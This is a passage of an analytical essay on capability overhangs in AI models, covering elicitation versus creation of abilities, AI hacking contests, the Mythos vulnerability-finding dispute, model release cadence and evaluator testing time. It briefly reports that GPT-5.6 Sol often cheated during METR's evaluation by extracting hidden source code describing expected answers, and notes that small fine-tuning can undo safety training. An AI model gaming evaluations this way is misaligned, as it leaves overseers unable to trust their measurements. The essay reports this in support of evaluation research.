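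Cai and colleagues dealt with this by showing the model step-by-step solutions to 20 such problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average score at 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But the solutions came from a teacher model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions expands what a model can solve. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do the same.

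Better evidence comes from artificial tasks in which researchers control what the model has learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to apply individual functions to strings of text, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. Ordinary training on the same data did not have this effect. *Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result with multi-part arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning helped with chains of three to five parts if the model had already trained on some two-part chains. Without those examples it did not help, although the model could do each part separately.

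*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. A model may have all the individual skills for a task but almost never combine them into a complete solution. Reinforcement learning can reward the combination if the model sometimes produces it, but otherwise makes no progress until someone supplies a few examples. Qu found this in experiments with three small models. A model that also lacks the individual skills needs to be taught them first.

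In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed a model developing a new method. They trained the model from scratch on a puzzle in which fixed rules replace a group of letters with a single letter, such as "dff" with "b". The task was to reduce a long string to one letter in at most 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit, and the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, a technique it had never seen in its original training.

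This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure out of familiar parts. It is less clear what the model couldn't do before, because the hard problems used the same rules as the easy ones and differed only in needing more tokens than the limit allowed. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of them the slow way. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, was trained to simplify logical circuits.

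Two other papers support the same conclusion. *ProRL* reports that longer reinforcement learning found strategies that base models did not reach even with extensive sampling. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model would almost never produce, provided the rewards are accurate and frequent enough to guide the model along the way. Yue and colleagues therefore seem to have been right about the fairly short training runs they examined, but their result doesn't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Outsiders can't easily run the same test on the leading companies' models, because it requires the base model, which the companies seldom release.

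### What a model could already reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to settle such cases by asking what behaviour the model could already produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling and search. They call this range of behaviour the model's "accessible support". The limit matters because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so without it one could say that nothing is ever new to the model. Training reveals an ability when it makes behaviour within the accessible support more reliable, and creates one when it extends that support.

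Their mathematics shows why revealing an ability can look like creating one. Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good answers but penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result of such training is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $q(y)$ is its probability afterwards, $R(y)$ is the reward, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the model was right once in 1,000 attempts before, it is now right about 96% of the time. If it was right once in a billion, it is still right only about once in 45,000. The first model appears to have gained an ability, and the second appears to have learned nothing, though the training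 changed the odds by the same factor in both.

Like the size of the overhang, this boundary depends on the budget, as Li and Liu acknowledge. The same training could count as revealing an ability for a large company but as creating it for a student with a laptop. The distinction still helps predict how much the training will cost and who could do it. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that a model already has, whereas teaching a new one takes more information and is easier to anticipate.

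### Public and closed weights

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so an evaluation that relies only on prompts could badly underestimate what people will get from it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. The demonstrations used for fine-tuning don't have to come from an expert. In Greenblatt and colleagues' own programming and mathematics experiments, the good demonstrations were answers from GPT-4, a closed model that anyone could pay to use. Evaluators should fine-tune a public model before its release, with at least the money and data that a determined user would have, because the developer can't withdraw the weights once people have copied them.

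Most users of a closed model can only prompt it and build software around it, so the relevant limit for them is the best result from any reasonable prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model possesses an ability if such a prompt can elicit it. They exclude prompts that supply the ability themselves, such as a translation request with a French dictionary attached. A score after fine-tuning may overstate what these users can do, but this is a sensible margin for error because someone may later find a prompt that works as well. The margin shrinks if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or someone steals the weights, because people outside the company can then fine-tune the model themselves.

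## Abilities discovered after release

Outside the laboratory, people find new abilities in AI models by accident, by competing for prizes or by checking a rival's claims. If someone demonstrates a new ability in a model already on sale, the model had it all along, because only the prompt, the budget or the software has changed. If the ability first appears in a newer model, someone has to run the older model on the same task to find out whether it had the ability too. Success shows that it did, provided the tester hasn't given away the answer, but failure is much weaker evidence because a better prompt might have worked.

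### Cases from 2022 to 2024

In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues replaced the worked examples used in earlier step-by-step prompting with one sentence added to the question, "Let's think step by step." The model wrote out its reasoning, then gave its final answer in response to a second prompt. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, released about two months earlier, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The original GPT-3 from 2020 also improved, though to a much lower level, so some of this ability had gone unused for almost two years.

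In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of chatting. Within days, Grant Slatton, a software engineer, reported that it played chess at roughly 1,800 Elo, the level of a good club player. The prompt had to look like the published record of a game, with the model supplying the next move. Slatton had earlier concluded from OpenAI's chat models that GPT could not play chess.

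*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites two cases from cybersecurity. In April 2024 Meta published a set of security tests on which models had success rates of 5% on one kind of memory error and 24% on a harder kind. Two months later Google's Project Naptime raised these to 100% and 76%, mainly by giving models the tools a human researcher would use, such as a debugger. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, which had been available since November 2023.

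The other case is InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles. Petrov and Volkov report that GPT-4o's success rate on it rose from 40% to 92% in five weeks of work. However, the 40% comes from a 2023 paper, and GPT-4o only came out in May 2024, so that score probably belongs to an older model, and part of the gain may be due to the change of model. Even so, GPT-4o did reach 92% about seven months after its release.

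### Palisade's prize contests

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, argue that an evaluation by a single team depends too much on that team's assumptions, and that evaluators should offer prizes to outsiders who can get better results from the models. In March 2025 they tried this at two capture-the-flag contests run by the company Hack The Box, where AI agents competed against human teams.

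The first contest had 20 challenges, lasted 48 hours and offered a prize pool of $7,500. To make entry easy, Palisade used only challenges an agent could solve on its own computer. These involved cryptography or working out what a program does. Palisade had tested its own agent, React&Plan, on similar problems, and set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half. The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was an annual event with 62 challenges of more varied kinds and more than 8,000 human teams.

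| Agent | First contest: solved (rank) | Second contest: solved (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 (20th) | 20 of 62 (859th) |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 of 20 (21st) | 5 of 62 (2,496th) |
| FCT | 19 of 20 (30th) | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | 19 of 20 (33rd) | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | 18 of 20 (34th) | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 of 20 (65th) | Did not enter |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 of 20 (66th) | 2 of 62 (3,199th) |
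| Palisade's Aider | Did not enter | 3 of 62 (2,953rd) |

In the first contest, the best agent finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of those that solved anything. Petrov and Volkov take this as evidence that open competition works, but one of Palisade's own entries, the ordinary Claude Code product with a prompt for this type of contest, solved as many challenges as the best outside team. Palisade's forecast was too low, and trying a second agent instead of relying on one would have corrected most of the error. The top four agents each missed only one challenge, so the contest couldn't show which was best. One of them took 17 hours to develop and another about 500.

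The AI teams did much worse in the second contest. About two thirds of its challenges required an agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade's software was not built to do. This can't be the only reason, because roughly 20 challenges didn't require such interaction and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved only five. CAI did better, finishing in roughly the top tenth of all registered teams. The two agents had finished one place apart in the first contest a week earlier, so an evaluator who had seen only that contest would have thought they were about equally good.

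Prizes are a cheap way to get a second opinion on what AI models can do. Even if CAI had won the entire $7,500, it would have earned only $15 an hour for its 500 hours of work. Palisade relied partly on people who wanted to compete anyway, and all nine security start-ups it invited declined or did not reply. Prizes work best when success is easy to check, as it is with a hidden string. The contests did not measure an elicitation gap for any particular model, because the teams chose their own models and nobody ran those models in a plain scaffold for comparison.

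### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to selected organisations to let them repair important software first. If models already on sale could do the same work, they had a large undiscovered capability, and restricting Mythos Preview would protect people much less than Anthropic hoped.

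AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair security flaws, replied within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, took two of the flaws from Anthropic's announcement and gave the relevant code to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight detected the first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The second, a subtler 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b fully explained it, Kimi K2 partly explained it, and one of the others labelled the code secure.

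Each model was given only the function (a short, self-contained part of a program) that contained the flaw, with some context about what it did. A model that called all code dangerous would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six of the models both the original function and the repaired version, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

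How much such a warning is worth depends on how often the model gives it when the code is sound:

$$\frac{P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{warning})}{P(\text{no flaw} \mid \text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{flaw})}{P(\text{no flaw})} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{flaw})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no flaw})}.$$

With Fort's figures, the last fraction is 1 divided by 12/18, or 1.5. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw. A warning then raises the chance of a flaw from 0.1% to about 0.15%, so a reviewer would have to check around 670 warnings to find each real flaw. Sound code picked at random would probably cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function that still looks much like the flawed one. Even so, the figure of eight out of eight is little evidence of how useful these models would be on a whole operating system.

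Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave models less help in a test reported in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It ran five models eight times on each flaw. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all more expensive than most of the models Fort had used. When the models got the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability, none fully identified either flaw. Opus 4.6 came closest on FreeBSD, naming the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after first proposing something else. GPT-5.4 put the right function first in two of its eight runs.

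Semgrep concludes that these models can't find the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints", and notes that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked. Semgrep's own FreeBSD results are more favourable to the models. When shown only the FreeBSD function, with no description of the flaw, all three leading American models identified the kind of flaw in every run. The conclusion fits the OpenBSD results better. When shown only the relevant function, the five models explained the flaw completely in 4 of 40 runs, and in one of those four the model ended by calling the code safe.

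Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, tested small models without showing them the exact function. AISLE wrote a simple scanner that has a model describe each file, search it for flaws, and then carry out several rounds of sceptical review. On the 1,653-line FreeBSD file, the three models from the earlier comparison found the flaw in 6 of 9 runs, down from 9 of 9 when they saw only the function. False alarms on the repaired code fell from 4 of 9 runs to 1 of 9. The last fraction in the formula therefore rose from 2.25 to 6 for these models. However, the false-alarm count includes only false reports of that one flaw, and a scanner may raise many others.

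GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of AISLE's runs on the whole file, but in only two of Semgrep's eight runs. With so few runs, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If the difference is real, Semgrep's simple prompt left some of the model's ability unused. However, AISLE had an advantage because it wrote its scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw, and its prompts included examples of common errors of the same general type.

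AISLE also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. This is the best evidence for AISLE's position, because nobody had told the model where to look. The scan of about 35,000 files yielded hundreds of possible flaws, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising. Several were real, previously unreported errors, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them. Another, in networking code, appears to be 26 years old, though its severity was still under investigation. All of this work, including the benchmark tests and a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

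The new errors show that a small model can both find and recognise flaws, but not that it can find everything Mythos Preview found. Fort reports no successful search for the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and acknowledges that the scanner would probably miss most of the flaws AISLE had earlier discovered in the encryption software OpenSSL.

A tester who shows a model the right file has already done a large part of the search. Picking that file at random out of 35,000 is about as unlikely as correctly guessing 15 coin tosses in a row. A rerun with an older model should therefore start from the same material as the original search. It should also include sound code as a control and be repeated enough times to separate ability from luck.

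Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) helps to settle the dispute by distinguishing finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). On about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Fort had asked the small models only to describe how they would use the FreeBSD flaw. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution to the main practical obstacle, and AISLE did not test the alternatives they suggested. There is therefore little sign that older models could exploit flaws as well as Mythos Preview.

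Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search also rose sharply, so the increase may not be due to a better model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

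All three companies in the dispute have a commercial interest in its outcome. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits if people believe the newest one is uniquely capable. AISLE sells a system that can use many different models, and argues that the value lies in the system. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model reads it, and sells such software. AISLE's and Semgrep's data are still useful because both published detailed results, including some that weaken their own headline claims.

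The clearest rerun used GPT-OSS-120b and its smaller version, GPT-OSS-20b. OpenAI released both models' weights in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic's announcement, so AISLE tested the same models that people could download then. When AISLE gave them the whole file, the larger model found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs and the smaller in two. Both found the 26-year-old error every time AISLE gave them the file that contained it.

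### The Jacobian conjecture and Claude Fable

The Jacobian conjecture comes from a question the mathematician Keller asked in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return as many new ones, each given by a polynomial formula. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

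On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the result with a computer proof system within a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

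The counterexample is easy to check but was very hard to find. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites the mathematician Terence Tao's count of the conditions in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. A general map of this size has 360 adjustable numbers. For its determinant to be constant, 1,329 other numbers must all be zero, so a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed.

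Fable 5 was a public model when Alpöge announced the result. Anthropic released it on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The public therefore had access for about 21 of the 40 days between release and announcement. As an employee, Alpöge may have had access for longer.

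It is less clear whether an outsider could have done the same, because Anthropic had not published the prompts or the model's output at the time, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, so people seem to have chosen the problem.

It is also unclear whether earlier models could have found the counterexample. Asking an older model to check the map would only test whether it can do the algebra. In a fair rerun, the model would try to settle the conjecture with the same budget as Fable, many attempts and no web access. Models trained after July 2026 are unsuitable for this test because their training data may contain the answer.

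Hindsight can make a discovery look easy here too. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, derives essentially the same map by hand. He fixes the third formula as $x + x^2y + x^3z$, which has $x$ as a factor. No formula in an invertible polynomial map can be factored like this, so any map that includes it and has a constant determinant must be a counterexample. He then assumes that $z$ appears only to the first power in the other two formulas:

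$$F_1 = a(x,y) + b(x,y)\,z, \qquad F_2 = c(x,y) + d(x,y)\,z.$$

The determinant now contains terms in $z^2$, terms in $z$ and terms without $z$. Van den Essen makes the $z^2$ and $z$ terms vanish and the remaining terms add up to a constant, taking the simplest choice each time. Every step uses ordinary algebra, and the resulting determinant is −1/9.

But van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 without finding this route. He took it only after a former student pointed out that the third formula in Alpöge's map can be factored. He had assumed it was "too much to hope for" that such a simple starting point would work. An older model might follow the same steps if given that formula, but this would not show that it could have found the counterexample by itself.

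### Failed searches go unreported

People usually announce the counterexamples they find with a model, but rarely the model's failures to find one. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes one such failure, a month of conversations with chatbots about the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture that produced neither a proof nor a counterexample. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Count Ex Machina, 2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro over 12 months. Fifteen successes would be a success rate of 50% if there were 30 attempts, but 1% if there were 1,500.

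This bias mainly distorts estimates of how often the model succeeds and how far a user should rely on it. It matters less for the claim that an ability exists, since one verified success is enough to establish that. The bias probably also affects the evidence on elicitation, since a team that improves a benchmark score from 5% to 100% is more likely to publish than a team that gains nothing.

One way to avoid selecting only successes is to choose problems at random before anyone knows which ones a model can solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. The researchers gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol and passed the unsolved ones to a stronger version, then to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models offered solutions to 125 of the 200, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A typical attempt cost under two dollars.

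About 84% of these answers passed a check by another copy of the same model, leaving around 105 apparent solutions, or just over half the sample. The real number may be lower, because no human experts checked the answers. In the first two rounds, about 60% of the counterexamples that passed were standard examples that a specialist would try early on, and some only exploited careless wording in the conjecture. Jenne and colleagues found some answers with at least moderate novelty, but most solutions seem much less impressive than the Jacobian counterexample.

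The 82 answers from the first round are still relevant to the overhang because they came from a single simple prompt with no mathematical guidance specific to the problem. The models may have been able to produce many of these answers for anyone who asked, and the mathematicians who posed the conjectures may either not have asked or not have received an answer. The experiment did not investigate which was the case.

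Selection also biases the delays in the table below downward, because the table can't include abilities that nobody has found yet. Each delay runs from a model's release to a public report of the ability, though someone may have noticed it privately before then.

| Case | Model released | Ability reported | Delay | Did the released model have the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | May 2022 | 2 months | Yes |
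| Step-by-step prompt, original GPT-3 | June 2020 | May 2022 | 23 months | Yes, to a lesser degree |
| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | September 2023 | Days | Yes |
| Project Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | June 2024 | 7 months | Yes, with better tools |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | May 2024 | December 2024 | 7 months | Yes, but the earlier 40% probably belongs to another model |
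| Palisade's contests, various models | Varied by team | March 2025 | Unknown | Yes, but with no baseline for comparison |
| FreeBSD flaw, GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months | Yes, when given the right function or file |
| Jacobian counterexample, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 40 days | Yes; unknown for earlier models |

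## Whether fast replacement leaves abilities unexplored

Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a new leading model about every nine and a half weeks. Several of the discoveries described above took seven or eight months, long enough for a developer to release three newer models. If people stop studying a model when its successor arrives, they may never find out everything it could do. That matters less if what they learned also applies to the successor.

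### How quickly new models arrive

The release dates below come mainly from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long companies support their software, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists each current model's earliest possible retirement date, one year after its release. The table leaves out smaller and specialised models and Anthropic's restricted Mythos models.

| OpenAI | Days since the previous model | Anthropic | Days since the previous model |
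|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | – | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | – |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 97 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 111 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 29 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 84 | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 77 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12 |
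| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 56 | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 84 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 75 | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 69 |

The average interval between model releases is 67 days for OpenAI and 66 for Anthropic. OpenAI's main models from GPT-4 to o1, released between March 2023 and December 2024, were about seven months apart, so its pace has roughly tripled.

More frequent releases may divide the same progress into smaller steps. If cybersecurity time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, 67 days is a little less than half a doubling. Some of these models are also likely to be further-trained versions of the same base model, so what people learned about one version is more likely to hold for the next.

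### How long old models stay available

An old model stays available for a while after a new one is released. OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its API, the service through which programmers use its models, for 43 months. More recent models have been available for less time. OpenAI's o3 will have been available for 20 months and GPT-5 for 16 when both shut down on 11 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 lasted 22 months and Opus 4.1 lasted 12. Opus 4.5 will have lasted 14 when it shuts down. Google promised to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro for at least 16 months. OpenAI has set no shutdown date for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, so some recent models may last longer.

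People who use a model through an application can lose it much sooner than those who use it through an API. GitHub (2026) announced that its programming assistant, Copilot, would drop Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 September, less than seven months after the model's release. Anthropic will keep it on its API until at least February 2027. After less than six months, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 for Codex users who sign in with ChatGPT, though programmers can still use it through the API.

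A year on the API is long enough for most of the discoveries in the previous section. All but one took eight months or less, though these figures leave out abilities that nobody has found yet. The exception, step-by-step prompting on the original GPT-3, took 23 months. On Anthropic's present schedule, a company could have retired GPT-3 almost a year before anyone tried that prompt on it.

Faster replacement also leaves less time for fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that prompting does not. Separately, OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Outsiders will then have no ordinary way to fine-tune OpenAI's closed models, old or new.

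Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to ones they need for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make old ones publicly available again someday. So far, Opus 3 is the only clear case of a model that stayed available after its formal retirement. Anthropic kept it open to paying subscribers, and to programmers who ask for it, but has not promised to do the same for every later model.

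### How long outside evaluators have

Evaluators outside the company usually have much less time with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. Many evaluations have no published duration, so the listed periods may not be typical.

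| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Only the evaluation of GPT-5 came close to that. METR received its first version of the model four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks on the evaluation.

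Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with more time, evaluators could design tests for the particular model, and repair and rerun tests that don't work. Without that time, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things, had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for part of the 12 days before its release. It decided to give no formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer to develop.

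Three working days is also very little compared with the effort behind known discoveries. The work that raised scores on the InterCode-CTF hacking puzzles took five weeks, and one entrant in Palisade's contests spent about 500 hours building an agent. But another entrant did equally well after 17 hours, so evaluators can sometimes find a lot in a short time.

More access doesn't guarantee a useful measurement. METR (2026) had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from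 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not treat any of these figures as robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond others of its time. That conclusion seems reasonable, but this method would have been poor at detecting an unexpected jump in ability.

Some models get less outside testing than their predecessors. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5. Evaluators can still test a model after release, but by then the developer has chosen the launch safeguards.

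### The "Frontier Lag" audit

Academic research is slower still. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in published studies lag behind the best available model. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with keywords such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model", and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a DeepSeek model to select, from titles and abstracts, papers that tested a named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers, many on medicine and the rest on law, programming, education, scientific reasoning and other subjects.

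To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score for each model. The version they used covers about 165 models and 1,470 results, or about nine per model. The scale is set so that GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. Models one major generation apart differ by about 12 points on average.

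For each paper, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = I(\text{best public model on the test date}) - I(\text{best model the paper tested}),$$

where $I$ is the index score. If researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the best public model was as good as Opus 4.5, the gap would be 7.9 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers. The median was 10.45 points, a little less than a generation, and the middle half of the papers ranged from 1.12 to 16.72. In 17% of papers, the best model tested was also the best one available. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). Among papers published in early 2026, the most common main model was GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

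A growing gap could mean that researchers are testing older models than before, that the best models are improving faster, or both. At least in medicine, testing older models seems to be part of the reason. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a separate analysis by Bin Tareaf and colleagues of 11,628 medical papers, which found a growing delay between the release of the newest model a paper names and the paper's publication.

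#### Why the gap is smaller in papers with dates

Of 4,757 papers with readable full text, only 18.4% stated when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers that had both a stated date and an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

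One possible reason is that 180 days is too short. If researchers ran their tests a year before publication, the 180-day assumption means comparing their models with rivals that did not yet exist. The median for the whole collection falls from 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication to 10.45 if they took place 180 days earlier and 3.83 if they took place 365 days earlier. The last figure is close to the 3.52 points among papers with stated dates, which suggests that a year may be more accurate.

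The papers with dates may also differ from the rest. Medical papers were more likely to state a date than programming papers (28% versus 5%), as were papers on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models compared with papers on other models. Researchers careful enough to record the date may also be more likely to choose a recent model. Applying the 180-day assumption to the 746 papers as well would help test these explanations. If their median rose to about 10 points, the assumption would account for most of the difference.

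Papers therefore lag behind the best models, but 10.45 points may be much too high an estimate of how outdated the models were when researchers tested them. The larger gap may still be more relevant to readers, because models continue to improve while a paper waits for publication. The conclusion that the gap is growing is more reliable, since it held under every assumption about dates that Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

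When a paper mentions only "ChatGPT", the audit's main analysis treats the model as GPT-3.5, which probably makes some papers look more outdated than they were. Choosing the version by date lowers the median gap to 9.01 points. The keyword search also missed papers, and a check of two related subject areas suggests it caught about 60% of the relevant ones.

#### Missing settings and broad conclusions

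Even a paper on a recent model may reveal little about what that model can do, because papers often don't report how the researchers ran it. Of 1,044 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% reported in the abstract whether that mode was on. In the full texts, the share was 21.2%. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any tools.

Many abstracts also state their conclusions about "AI" or language models as a whole. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% do this, and it has become more common each year. A reader who sees that "AI" fails at some medical task may not realise that the researchers tested one older model with its reasoning switched off.

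Testing an older model does not make a paper wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. A study of GPT-4o can be correct about GPT-4o, and the newest model might fail the same test. Finding out would require repeating the study with a newer model. If outdated models were producing many false negatives, one might expect papers with negative conclusions to have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. The audit found no clear difference (−0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20).

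The audit also shows that academic researchers keep studying a model after it is replaced. GPT-4 was the most common main model in papers until the autumn of 2025, two and a half years after its release. There is little published research on the newest models.

### The argument that the overhang is growing

The LessWrong post that warned about red lines attributes the overhang to competition. Researchers can either study a company's current model or build the next one, and competing companies mostly choose to build. The post describes a hypothetical developer that starts a new generation only once it is confident that it has found everything the last one can do. The overhang would then be much smaller.

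Another LessWrong post argues that nobody can set an upper limit on what today's models could do. Its example is the claim that a strong team with four years and a tenth of the original training computation could get current models to automate 95% of AI research tasks, which most people would doubt but no experiment has ruled out. It suggests that the last models people fully explored were BERT, a 2018 language model, and ResNet-50, a 2015 image-recognition model, because thousands of researchers worked on them for years. One reply is that trends and a serious effort could still give a fairly good idea of the limit, even without proof.

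Competition explains why developers might neglect old models, but not how much of those models' ability goes unexplored. Commenters on the first post gave several reasons to think that little is missed.

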